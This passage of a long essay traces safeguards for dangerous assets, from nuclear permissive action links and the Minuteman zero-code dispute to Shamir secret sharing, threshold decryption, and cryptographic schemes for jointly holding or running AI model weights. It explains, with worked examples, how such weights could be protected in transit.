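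Stevens suggests that someone testing a lock may need deep knowledge of the technology more than independence from its designers. The case for drawing a two-person team from separate organisations still holds, because a second custodian has to recognise a theft and refuse to join it, not find flaws in the lock. But a company that brings in only outsiders to attack its controls may get the same false reassurance that the National Security Agency gave Sandia.

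Weapons designers recognised that the early locks were fairly easy to wire around. They buried later PALs deep inside the weapon and, in more recent designs, enclosed the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. Breaking the skin irreparably damages the weapon. In 1961, Livermore's scientists had given up on building an indestructible lock and started trying to make tampering with the lock ruin the weapon instead. By 1964 they had shown that this approach could work, and designers later used it in weapons with CAT D and CAT F locks.

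If someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass one of these locks, the weapon stops working until the plant that built it has reassembled it. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. The theft would still be dangerous because the thief would have the nuclear material, but having the weapon and enough time would no longer be sufficient to use it, as it was with the Thor keyway. This protection is hard to reproduce for model weights because a thief who ruins one copy of a file can still have another.

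According to Stevens, Sandia took over the work on self-protecting systems in 1963 and set up a division to attack those systems. The engineers had no performance specification, because nobody had defined the threats or how a weapon should respond to them. They finished in 1965, and Sandia shelved the technology until a customer wanted it.

In the meantime, American troops in Europe had to be ready to destroy the weapons if an enemy was about to overrun them. They would fasten explosive charges to the outside of every weapon in a store and set off the charges, or burn the weapons with liquid fuel as a last resort. A Los Alamos study in 1960 had found that, with certain bomb designs, one weapon's explosion could affect its neighbours and risk a nuclear detonation. When the Army became concerned in 1964 about destroying so many weapons at once, Sandia offered to develop a system that would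 fire the charges at intervals, but the offer was not taken up.

Stevens later toured storage sites in Europe and was impressed by how quickly the troops could carry out the drill, but troubled by the damage it would do to the surroundings. Unlike a lock that responds to tampering, the drill also relied on an officer to choose the right moment. Acting too early would destroy weapons that were never in danger, and by acting too late the officer might already have lost them.

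### The unlocking code and the order to use the weapon

A PAL code unlocks a weapon but does not authorize anyone to use it. Authorization comes in a separate order, which the receiving forces verify with other codes. The codes that the American president carries are for identification and authentication and do not unlock weapons. Jimmy Carter once left his in clothes that went to the dry cleaner, but nobody could have armed a weapon with them.

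Different people can therefore hold the two kinds of code. The military has distributed PAL codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, and has guarded the codes for authorising use much more closely. Some air bases keep PAL codes on site, apparently in encrypted form, and must destroy them among the first items in an emergency. Keeping the codes in too many places gives a thief more chances to find one, but if too few places hold them, an enemy could destroy all those sites and leave the surviving weapons locked.

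When B-1 bombers were on alert, crews unlocked the permissive action links (PALs) in their weapons before take-off. A separate coded switch then prevented them from releasing an armed weapon until they received an authorisation code. The PAL protected the bomb on the ground, where a thief or an ally might reach it, while the coded switch restrained the crew in flight.

The locks also don't check whether the order behind a code is legitimate. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) reports that Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later researched nuclear command, maintained that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. If Blair was right, people further down the chain could have checked the order correctly and still obeyed a forgery. A service that releases the key to a model's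 weights has the same problem, because a request can pass every technical check even when the person who approved it had no authority to do so.

### Fourteen years to fit the locks in Europe

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave Kennedy's programme the top rating available. But in July 1964, a month before the programme was due to finish, the Department of Defense (1964) sent the White House a modified schedule that ran into 1966.

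Many weapons still had no PALs in July 1974, when Greek officers overthrew the president of Cyprus and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, hosted American nuclear weapons. During the crisis, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned that many of the tactical weapons were unlocked and, reportedly, that some local commanders wanted the weapons.

Schlesinger gave an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, according to *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, an official Department of Defense history. Censors have blacked out the order's content, but he was probably having the nuclear weapons removed. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries "had been secured" (National Security Archive, 2019).

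The worry returned the following year, after Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey and Turkey had begun closing American bases. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the weapons stores. To avoid an incident, Schlesinger planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and to remove the weapons. He needed Turkish cooperation for that, or at least no interference. Good locks would have given him more time, but he would still have wanted to remove the weapons.

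The military finished fitting PALs in about 1976, but the locks varied widely in strength. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed nineteen years earlier as an interim measure for certain bombs. A weapon could count as having a PAL whether its lock had a handful of digits and could be taken apart in an afternoon, or had a tamper response that would ruin the weapon.

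### Always and never

Designers call the underlying problem "always/never". Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, an announcement of a documentary on the subject, states that weapons must always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. A lock helps with "never", but it adds another thing that must go right before the weapon will work.

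Commanders had good reason to dislike relying on transmitted codes. A broken lock disables one weapon, but if the message containing the code fails to arrive, every weapon waiting for it stays locked. This is most likely during a nuclear attack, when headquarters and radio stations would be among the targets. Wiesner accurately called the delivery of codes a problem of communication and management, but that can't have reassured officers who expected to lose communications in the first hour. A tamper response adds another danger because an enemy might find a way to trigger it and disable the weapon.

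The Navy largely avoided the problem by not using PALs at sea. It is hard to get a message to a submarine, no foreign custodians are on board, and thieves are unlikely to reach the weapons. Instead, launching a submarine's missiles took several keys and the participation of most of the crew. The Navy later added a coded control to its missile submarines, and some of its other weapons had PALs that were active only when the weapons were ashore. The Navy used the locks where capture was most likely, which seems a sensible way to decide where they are worth the trouble.

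The other services eventually accepted the locks, largely because the locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis they wanted to spread weapons out so that an enemy couldn't destroy or capture them all at once. Each additional site with unlocked weapons meant more people who could use one without permission, but locks let commanders disperse the weapons and keep the codes at headquarters. Kennedy had also halted new deployments, so refusing the locks probably meant having fewer weapons in Europe.

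This history is relevant to any lock that delays urgent work. Staff who see only the delay will look for ways around the lock. They are more likely to accept it if it allows something their managers would otherwise forbid, such as keeping a valuable object at a site the managers don't fully trust.

### The zeros on the Minuteman panel

Burr reports Blair's judgement that American nuclear command during the Cold War leaned "much more strongly toward always". Blair's best-known evidence concerns the Minuteman missile. In August 1963, officials put off deciding whether to fit PALs to the missile until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later said he had personally seen to it that the locks were installed.

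Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, agreed that the Minuteman force had locks but wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had quietly set the code to eight zeros. When Blair was a launch officer in the early 1970s, his checklist required the crew to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him. In Blair's account, SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with an authorised one.

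The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 manual, the dials on the panel that unlocked the missiles stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and a crew member simply turned a switch. The 1978 manual added a step in which the crew dialled in an unlock code. Between the two manuals, according to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command took the enabling code out of the launch centres and installed new panels that needed a code from outside, which would arrive with the launch order.

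The Air Force's denial may be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the command to the missiles. The missiles may therefore have received a different number, stored in the launch centre, while the dials stayed at zero. Blair's main point still largely holds, because the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, whatever the digits were. Until 1977, the only real barrier to an unauthorised launch was the need for several officers to take part.

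Blair had pressed the Air Force and Congress to activate the locks, and in 1977 he published an article about terrorists seizing launch centres. SAC's history gives a less dramatic reason for the change. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it planned to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That broke the two-person rule, and SAC needed a technical safeguard to make up for it. (Crews had been sleeping on duty for years anyway, according to Blair, and the Air Force had turned a blind eye.)

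The new lock therefore made an unauthorised launch harder, but SAC gave up some of the added security by relaxing its watch on the crews. Sagan later warned about this kind of overcompensation. The trade was probably still good for missile launches, since one officer awake without the code is less dangerous than two with the code in the room. It would be worse where a person left alone could do serious harm without the code, for example by copying a file that someone else had already unlocked.

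## Since 1979: splitting one key among several holders

Cutting an encryption key into pieces leaves each holder with less to guess, as does dividing the digits of a mechanical nuclear lock between two people. If eight people each hold 32 bits of a 256-bit key, seven of them working together have only 2³² combinations left to try, or about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Cryptographers have better ways to split a key, in which a group even one share short learns nothing about it.

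### Splitting a key in two

The simplest method uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. To split a key between two people, a computer generates a random string as long as the key and gives it to one of them. It then XORs that string with the key and gives the result to the other. If the key is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the other share is 1101. XORing the two shares brings back 1011.

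The key is the XOR of two shares, each of which looks random on its own. Someone whose share is 1101 can't rule out any four-bit key, because each of the 16 possible keys goes with exactly one possible partner share, and all 16 are equally likely. The same is true for a 256-bit key, and a faster computer doesn't help. The method works for any number of holders, but recovering the key always requires all of their shares.

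### Any two of three

A rule such as "any six of eleven" is harder to enforce with padlocks than a two-person rule. *How to Share a Secret* (1979), by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. This takes 462 padlocks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and every scientist has to carry 252 keys.

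Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. The person splitting the secret, called the dealer, picks a random polynomial of this kind whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each holder its value at a different nonzero point. Any k holders can then combine their values to work out the polynomial and recover the secret.

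Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. The dealer picks a random slope, in this case 17, which gives the line

f(x) = 42 + 17x

The shares are f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. If the first and third holders meet, they can work out the line's slope: it rises by 93 − 59 = 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. They then go back one step from 59 to get 59 − 17 = 42.

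The first holder alone knows only that f(1) = 59. If the secret were 58, the slope would be 1. If it were 90, the slope would be 66, because 90 + 66 = 156, which wraps round to 59. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the first holder cannot rule out any of them. If the arithmetic did not wrap and the slope had to be positive, the first holder would know that the secret was less than 59.

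For a real key, the dealer uses a much larger prime than 97 or splits the key into blocks, and each share is about as long as the key. The polynomial has to be truly random. Schneier warns in *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* that a poor random number generator weakens the whole scheme. If a dealer always used a slope of 17, to take an extreme case, any holder who knew this could find the secret alone.

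Other people had the same idea at about the same time. Blakley's *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys* described a scheme in which the secret is a point and the shares are hyperplanes that pass through it. In two dimensions the hyperplanes are lines, and any two of them cross at the point. A single line narrows down where the point is, so a careful designer uses only one of the point's coordinates as the secret. Chaum's *How to Keep a Secret Alive* stated that a 1979 technical report, also by Chaum, had published a similar technique before either of the others.

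### Simmons and the shared control of weapons

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, did much of the early work on using these schemes. In the 1960s he had led the group that developed the first permissive action link, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*, and he described its purpose as separating possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it. Key splitting similarly separates possession of an encrypted file from the ability to decrypt it.

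*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) treats threshold schemes as a generalisation of the two-person rule, but argues that real organisations need more than a simple count of holders. One example is a treaty under which an action needs the agreement of two members of a Russian team and two of an American team. With four people on each team, an ordinary 4-of-8 threshold would let the four Americans act without any Russians. A simple solution is to XOR-split the key into a Russian part and an American part, then share each part within its own team so that any two members can recover it. This is dual-key custody with a two-person rule inside each organisation, and it would suit a company and a government agency that share control of a shipment of model weights.

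Key holders may also differ in rank. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one, so that any three shares could sign a cheque. Simmons objected that the most senior people would have the most secret material to look after. A thief could also get all three shares by robbing the president alone. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a geometric alternative in which everyone holds a single point. Cabinet ministers' points all lie on one line, and generals' points lie on a plane that contains it. Two ministers can find the line, while three generals, or a minister and two generals, can find the plane. Either the line or the plane is enough to recover the code.

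*Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, by Simmons, describes the case most like a transfer, a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime, a distant commander wants to prevent the officers from launching even if all twelve conspire. If war looks likely, the commander wants any two of them to be able to launch, in case an attack destroys headquarters. Simmons's solution was to hand out the twelve shares in advance but make them useless until the commander sends one more piece of information. One way to do this is to XOR the launch code with a random string, split the result into shares for the officers, and keep the string at headquarters. The commander then has only one short message to send in a crisis.

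A company could use the same method to send encrypted weights and the recipient's shares weeks ahead, and release the last piece only after both sides had checked the shipment. Revoking access is difficult. Simmons wanted the commander to be able to cancel the delegation, which meant changing the launch code each time. He told Sandia Lab News that he never found an effective way for a president to regain control of weapons once someone had unlocked them. A company that has let the recipient decrypt the weights is worse off, because changing the key does not affect a readable copy.

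### When one machine holds the whole key

Splitting protects a key only while the shares are apart. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, three executives insert magnetic cards into a device, which makes a temporary copy of the signing key, uses it and destroys it. Shamir pointed out that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secrets between uses. It still has to be protected against alteration, since an altered device could keep the key. A thief who gets the key to a shipment of weights that way can decrypt any copy of the ciphertext without needing the shares again.

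The same weakness exists at the start, when the dealer knows the key. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, observed that parties in commercial and international settings often have no dealer they all trust. They described a lock into which two people each secretly enter a random number. The lock adds the numbers digit by digit, ignoring carries, and uses the result as its combination. If the entries are 4712 and 8569, the combination is 2271, and neither person knows it.

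The two authors extended this to rules with spare holders. Three bank vice-presidents can each contribute a random number and then split it between the other two. Any two of them can then assemble the whole combination, because they know their own numbers and can jointly recover the third's. No single person has to be trusted with the whole combination, which only the lock holds.

In a weight transfer, this stops any one engineer at the source from choosing the key and remembering it. It doesn't protect against the operator of the encrypting machine, because that machine acts as the lock and also holds the unencrypted weights.

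The people who combine shares may cheat too. In the example above, suppose the third holder enters 91 instead of the true share, 93. The line through 59 and 91 rises by 16 a step, so the machine gives the first holder the wrong secret, 43. The third holder knows that lowering the share by 2 raised the result by 1, and subtracts 1 to get the true secret, 42.

Simmons reviewed several schemes that detect a false share, including one that also identifies the person who entered it. Recovering the secret despite one false share requires extra shares, for a total of four when the threshold is two. Dealers can also cheat or make mistakes, so later schemes for verifiable secret sharing let holders check their shares when they receive them. In one common design, the dealer takes a public number g and publishes g⁴² and g¹⁷. The first holder, whose share is 59 = 42 + 17, can then check that g⁵⁹ is the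 product of the two published values. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can work back from the published values to the secret in a reasonable time. A powerful enough computer could still defeat this protection, but not the protection in Shamir's scheme.

Simmons thought an immediate check was vital when an action takes effect far away. A missile crew, for example, should know that they have enabled the warhead before they launch it. Similarly, custodians of model weights should make sure that their key shares work before the source deletes its own copy.

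### Decrypting without assembling the key

In threshold decryption, the holders each apply their own share of the key to the ciphertext and send on only the result. A computer then combines these partial results into the decrypted output without assembling the key.

A common method relies on a property of powers. Suppose that unwrapping a data key means taking a number c from the package and raising it to a secret power x. If one person holds x₁ and another holds x₂, and the two add up to x, then

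c^x = c^(x₁ + x₂) = c^(x₁) × c^(x₂)

Each holder calculates one of the factors on their own machine. In practice the numbers are again too large for anyone to work back from a factor to the share used to calculate it. Multiplying the factors gives c^x, which is enough to unwrap this data key, but x never exists in one place. With Shamir shares, each holder first multiplies their share by a weight determined by which holders are taking part.

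The main advantage of threshold decryption is that the holders must cooperate again for each package and can refuse the next one. If they assemble the wrapping key instead, whoever records it can open every past and future package wrapped with it.

The package they do agree to open gets no such protection. The machine that combines the results holds the whole data key, and it or another machine then uses the key to decrypt the weights. The operator may be able to keep the readable copy this produces. Digital signatures don't have this problem, because the output is a signature, which its owner usually wants to show to other people. Threshold methods therefore protect a signing key better than they protect the contents of an encrypted file. Fixing this would require keeping the weights split even while the model runs, which is much harder.

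### Hardware security modules

Many organisations instead combine the shares, or use the key, inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses keys but is designed to keep anyone from reading them out. An operator can use the module to unwrap a data key, for example, only if enough holders have presented their cards or passwords.

*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a nuclear control device, carried on airborne command posts, that blew itself up to protect its keys. Tests showed that fragments of chip 1 mm across survived the explosion. Programmers then rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than 1 mm apart on the chip, so that no single fragment would reveal the key.

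A module can also fail without anyone opening it. Banks manage cash machine keys by giving two people numbers that add up to the key. According to the chapter, combining keys by addition or XOR left these systems open to attacks through the devices' own commands, even though the split itself was mathematically sound. A module for model weights has a more basic limit. It can protect the data key well, but it has to pass that key, or the decrypted weights, to the much larger machines that run the model.

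### Replacing shares

Holders leave, and thieves may collect shares one at a time over several years. Shamir proposed replacing the polynomial with a new one that has the same value at zero. In the example, adding 30x to the line gives 42 + 47x. Without assembling the secret, the holders add 30, 60 and 90 to their shares, which become 89, 39 and 86 after wrapping round. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 59, and later steals the third holder's new one, 86, will calculate a secret of 94 instead of 42.

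Renewing the shares helps only if the holders destroy their old shares and no thief already has enough of them to rebuild the key. Renewal also leaves the key unchanged, so it doesn't protect against someone who recorded the key when the holders last assembled it.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic at the internet's root

The best-documented ceremonies for using a closely guarded key protect the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Its DNSSEC extension lets computers check signatures on the directory's entries, and those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. IANA, the organisation that looks after the key, keeps it in hardware security modules inside safes in El Segundo, California, and has a complete replica of the facility in Culpeper, Virginia. Outsiders called trusted community representatives take part in each ceremony. According to Schneier (2020),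 in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, everyone checks each step and the event is livestreamed. After a few hours, the participants separate and seal the pieces and return them to the safes.

The 40th ceremony was due on 12 February 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance couldn't open one of the safes because part of the lock would not retract. Some participants had already flown in. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock. On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at midnight, about three days late.

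The jam was only a nuisance. IANA told users in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the service would continue without interruption, and the organisers had the Virginia site as a backup. They also work about a quarter ahead, according to Domain Incite (2020), so a delay of a few days made no difference.

The next ceremony was a harder test because the pandemic kept participants away. Without the ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started failing in July 2020. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four of the representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who acted for them at the April ceremony with as few people in the room as possible. The organisers also prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, since nobody knew when they could next meet.

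This was a sensible response, which the organisers made public and their board approved. But it left employees of one group of organisations holding keys that normally go to outsiders to prevent those employees from acting alone. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a military version of this problem, in which a commander's death should not leave a deputy with both halves of a key. The custodians of model weights could avoid it by naming deputies in advance, each from the same organisation as the person they would replace.

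### The cryptographers' lost election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, split the key for its 2025 election among three trustees, with no spare shares. Members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November using Helios, an open-source system that could not produce the result without a partial decryption from every trustee. Two trustees uploaded theirs, but the third had permanently lost their part of the key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement quoted in Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

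Nobody could read the result, so the association voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. The trustee who had lost the key resigned. The association also promised clearer written procedures and a 2-of-3 threshold.

The original rule was meant to prevent any two trustees from conspiring to read individual votes. It may also have reflected a limit of the software. Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a podcast episode about the failure, points out that Helios did not yet support k-of-n thresholds, more than four decades after Shamir's paper. Under the new rule, the election can survive the loss of one key, but two dishonest trustees can read the votes.

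### Choosing k and n

Raising k, the number of shares needed to recover the key, makes collusion harder but losing the key more likely. Shamir suggested setting n, the total number of shares, to 2k − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. The holders can then lose k − 1 shares and still recover the key, while a thief who steals k − 1 shares learns nothing about it.

The table shows the trade-off when each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and a 5% chance of giving it up to a thief, willingly or not. Both figures are invented, and all the events are assumed to be independent.

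| Rule | Chance that the holders lose the key | Chance that thieves get the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3-of-3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-12 | Almost zero | 12% |
| 2-of-3 in each of two organisations, with both needed | 1.4% | 0.005% |

On these assumptions, the IACR's change from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes losing the key about 20 times less likely and theft almost 60 times more likely. That makes sense for a society whose trustees are more likely to be forgetful than dishonest. Simmons's missile battery is at the other extreme, with 66 pairs of officers who could conspire, but its commander expects casualties. If each officer has only a 50% chance of surviving an attack, there is still a 99.7% chance that at least two of the twelve will survive.

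The assumption of independence is the least realistic. The pandemic kept the root key's representatives at home at the same time, and colleagues in one company have the same managers and often the same computer systems. Adding more colleagues does little to protect against these shared causes of failure. This is a reason to prefer the arrangement in the last row, where a thief who has corrupted everyone in one organisation still needs two people in the other.

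A strict rule suits a transfer of weights better than it suits an election. As long as the source keeps its own copy, it can recover from a lost key by encrypting the weights again and sending another shipment. A theft can't be undone, so it makes sense to require both organisations, and perhaps every holder, to take part while the weights are in transit.

If the source deletes its copy and the destination stores only ciphertext, losing too many shares afterwards would make the model unrecoverable. Shamir's scheme lets custodians add spare shares without changing the existing ones. In the example, a fourth holder would receive f(4) = 110, which wraps round to 13. The custodians need to issue and test these spares before the source deletes its copy.

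## Since 2018: attempts to split the model itself

Splitting a key controls who can decrypt the weights, but once enough holders cooperate, someone has a readable copy. Dual-key custody would be much stronger if two custodians could run a model together without either ever holding all of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) discusses this idea as shared model governance, in which several parties control a model and nobody can train or run it unless they all agree. The paper treats every proposed way of doing this as an open problem.

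### Giving each party some of the layers

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine a list of numbers, then passes the results (its activations) to the next layer. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, DeepMind, 2018) proposed giving some layers to one party and the rest to another. For example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others. Alice passes the input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her weights.

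Bob needs Alice for every run unless he can make a replacement for her layer. Martic and colleagues called this problem "model completion". To measure how hard it was, they trained a model, reset one part of it to random values, and retrained it on the original task until it performed as well as before. They then compared the amount of retraining with the amount of original training. If the retraining is close to 0% of the original, Alice can't stop Bob from running the model, because he can replace her layer with very little training. At 100%, replacing it takes him as much training as starting from scratch.

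| Model | Task | Retraining cost, depending on the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognising photographs | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | Recognising photographs | 34–36% |
| A3C | Atari games | 11–66% |
| Rainbow | Atari games | 39–52% with a record of the trained model's play, 70–71% without |
| IMPALA | Tasks in a simulated 3D world | 39–51% |

These are medians for the retraining method that needed the least training of those the team tried. The number of missing weights made surprisingly little difference. In A3C, replacing the layer with 93% of the weights took about a third as much training as the original model, while replacing the first layer, with less than 1% of them, took about two-thirds. Bob could also settle for a slightly worse model. ResNet50 recovered 80% of its improvement over an untrained network with between 1% and 8% of the training it had originally needed to reach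 that level.

The models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. They are also upper bounds on the attacker's cost, because a determined attacker might find a faster method. If the 40% figure did hold for a model that cost $78 million to train, the estimate for GPT-4 that RAND cited, Bob would need about $31 million as well as the training data. That would stop a lone engineer but not a government, which may be in Bob's position when weights are transferred to a government facility.

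Bob also learns more about Alice's layer each time the model runs. He receives the layer's activations, and if he also knows the inputs, he can train a substitute to reproduce those activations. Related schemes that protect a model by shuffling numbers have already failed in this way. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) mentions an attack that recovered the weights from such a scheme.

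Splitting by layers is attractive for its speed, and developers already spread large models over many processors. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, tested a version with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. It produced about 40 tokens a second on one machine, and about one a second when the layers were divided among the owner's machine and two sets of servers on the internet. A frontier model could probably run this way today, and faster if the custodians' machines were in the same building. But each party could read the layers it held, and only the others' refusal to collude would keep it from getting the rest.

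Splitting a model by layers is a poor way to protect a shipment, because a thief who stole one of the two halves would have working layers rather than ciphertext.

### Computing on shares of the weights

In secure multiparty computation, each party can hold a share of every weight. With two parties, one share is a random number and the other is the weight minus that number. As with XOR shares, neither share alone reveals anything about the weight.

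Suppose a layer has two weights, 7 and 12, and receives the inputs 3 and 2. The output should be 7 × 3 + 12 × 2 = 45. If numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as in the example of Shamir's scheme, the parties could calculate it like this:

| | Share of first weight | Share of second weight | Result for inputs 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 50 | 80 | 310, which wraps round to 19 |
| Second party | 54 | 29 | 220, which wraps round to 26 |
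| Sum | 7 | 12 | 45 |

Each party does its own multiplication without seeing the other's shares. However, the parties must not see both the inputs and the outputs, because they could use them to work out the weights. If an output depends on two weights, for example, the outputs for two different inputs would usually be enough to solve for both. The parties therefore keep the activations in shares as well, which means multiplying shares by shares. If the weight is w = w₁ + w₂ and the input is x = x₁ + x₂, their product includes w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and neither party has both factors of either term.

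The standard solution uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The parties receive shares of all three in advance. They then reveal w − a and x − b to each other, which look random to anyone who doesn't know a and b. The product they want is

wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

Each party can calculate its own share of the right-hand side, so a linear layer needs only one exchange of messages.

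The nonlinear steps between these multiplications are much harder. A simple one replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose the parties treat any number above 48 as negative. The first party can't tell from its share, 19, whether the total is above 48, because the other share could be anything. The parties have to work this out together over several rounds of messages, without revealing the total. Language models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots.

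Multiplication takes up most of the work when a model runs normally. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models on hidden data and found that the nonlinear steps take up most of it once cryptography is involved. Of those systems, 54 use approximations or modify the model, mostly to make these steps less demanding. Custodians who adopted one of these 54 would be running a slightly different model from the one they received, and would have to test it again.

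The protection also depends on how the parties behave. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and at most tries to learn something from the messages it receives. A corrupt engineer who can change one party's software may make that party deviate from the protocol.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original numbers. Martic and colleagues pointed out that several parties could control how a model is used by sharing the decryption key. The parties could use threshold decryption on the model's output and would never need to decrypt the weights.

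Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers. After a certain number of multiplications the computer has to refresh them, which is slow, and approximating the nonlinear steps takes many multiplications. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) generated a token with Llama 3 8B in under 100 seconds on a graphics processor, but they encrypted only the user's prompt, and the server held the weights in readable form. Encrypting the weights too would make each multiplication take more computation.

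Much of the research is designed for a company that sells access to its model. The methods are meant to hide the customer's prompt from the company, and often the weights from the customer, but the company keeps a full readable copy of the weights. This limits their use for custody, because two custodians who don't trust each other need a system in which nobody has such a copy. PUMA is one example, in which three parties hold shares of the weights.

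### Minutes per token

The table compares some of the best published speeds with the speed of ordinary use. Das and colleagues report the figures for PUMA, BumbleBee (which combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption) and SIGMA (two parties and a dealer), and Shrestha and colleagues report the ordinary speed.

| System | Weights | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
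| Ordinary use, one machine | 8 billion | 0.025 seconds | None |
| SIGMA | 13 billion | 38 seconds, excluding preparation | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of key material sent in advance |
| Cachemir | 8 billion | Under 100 seconds | Only the encrypted input and output |
| PUMA | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

The systems differ in what they hide, from whom, and which overheads they count. For example, *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token for PUMA, while the lower figure in the table excludes the time spent processing the prompt. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one with directly comparable results.

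The slowdown from ordinary use is so large that these differences hardly matter. A 500-token answer takes about 13 seconds on one ordinary machine and could take Cachemir nearly 14 hours. Das and colleagues also projected how PUMA's and SIGMA's methods would perform on a model with 405 billion weights. PUMA's would take about 2.6 hours per token, or 54 days for a 500-token answer. SIGMA's would take about six and a half minutes per token, but each query would require 4.9 TB of key material, around six times the size of the model at two bytes per weight. SIGMA's method would also need a dealer whom both parties trust.

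The traffic also causes a security problem. At 70 billion weights, the three multiparty methods would exchange between 18 and 58 GB per token, exceeding RAND's SL5 egress limit of 50 GB a month within three tokens. A custodian would have to lift the limit to run the model, and stolen data would be hard to spot among so much legitimate traffic.

In 2024, Reuel and colleagues cited a slowdown of about 100 times for both multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption, and called for demonstrations of shared governance. For a language model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues put the slowdown at between 1,000 and 100,000 times. The methods have become faster since 2024, but the models they can handle have barely grown:

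- **Homomorphic encryption:** Cachemir is 67 times faster than THOR, a 2025 system, on ordinary processors. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes another system, which cut the time to process a 128-token input on one graphics processor from about 28 minutes with THOR to about six.
- **Multiparty computation:** *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a 26% reduction on SIGMA's time for BERT-large, a small language model. One run takes about three seconds, 2.4 GB of messages and 37 GB of key material.
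- **Model size:** The largest conventional model that anyone has run with full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion weights since 2024. One team has reached 16.4 billion with a model that uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token, and another has reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the calculation.

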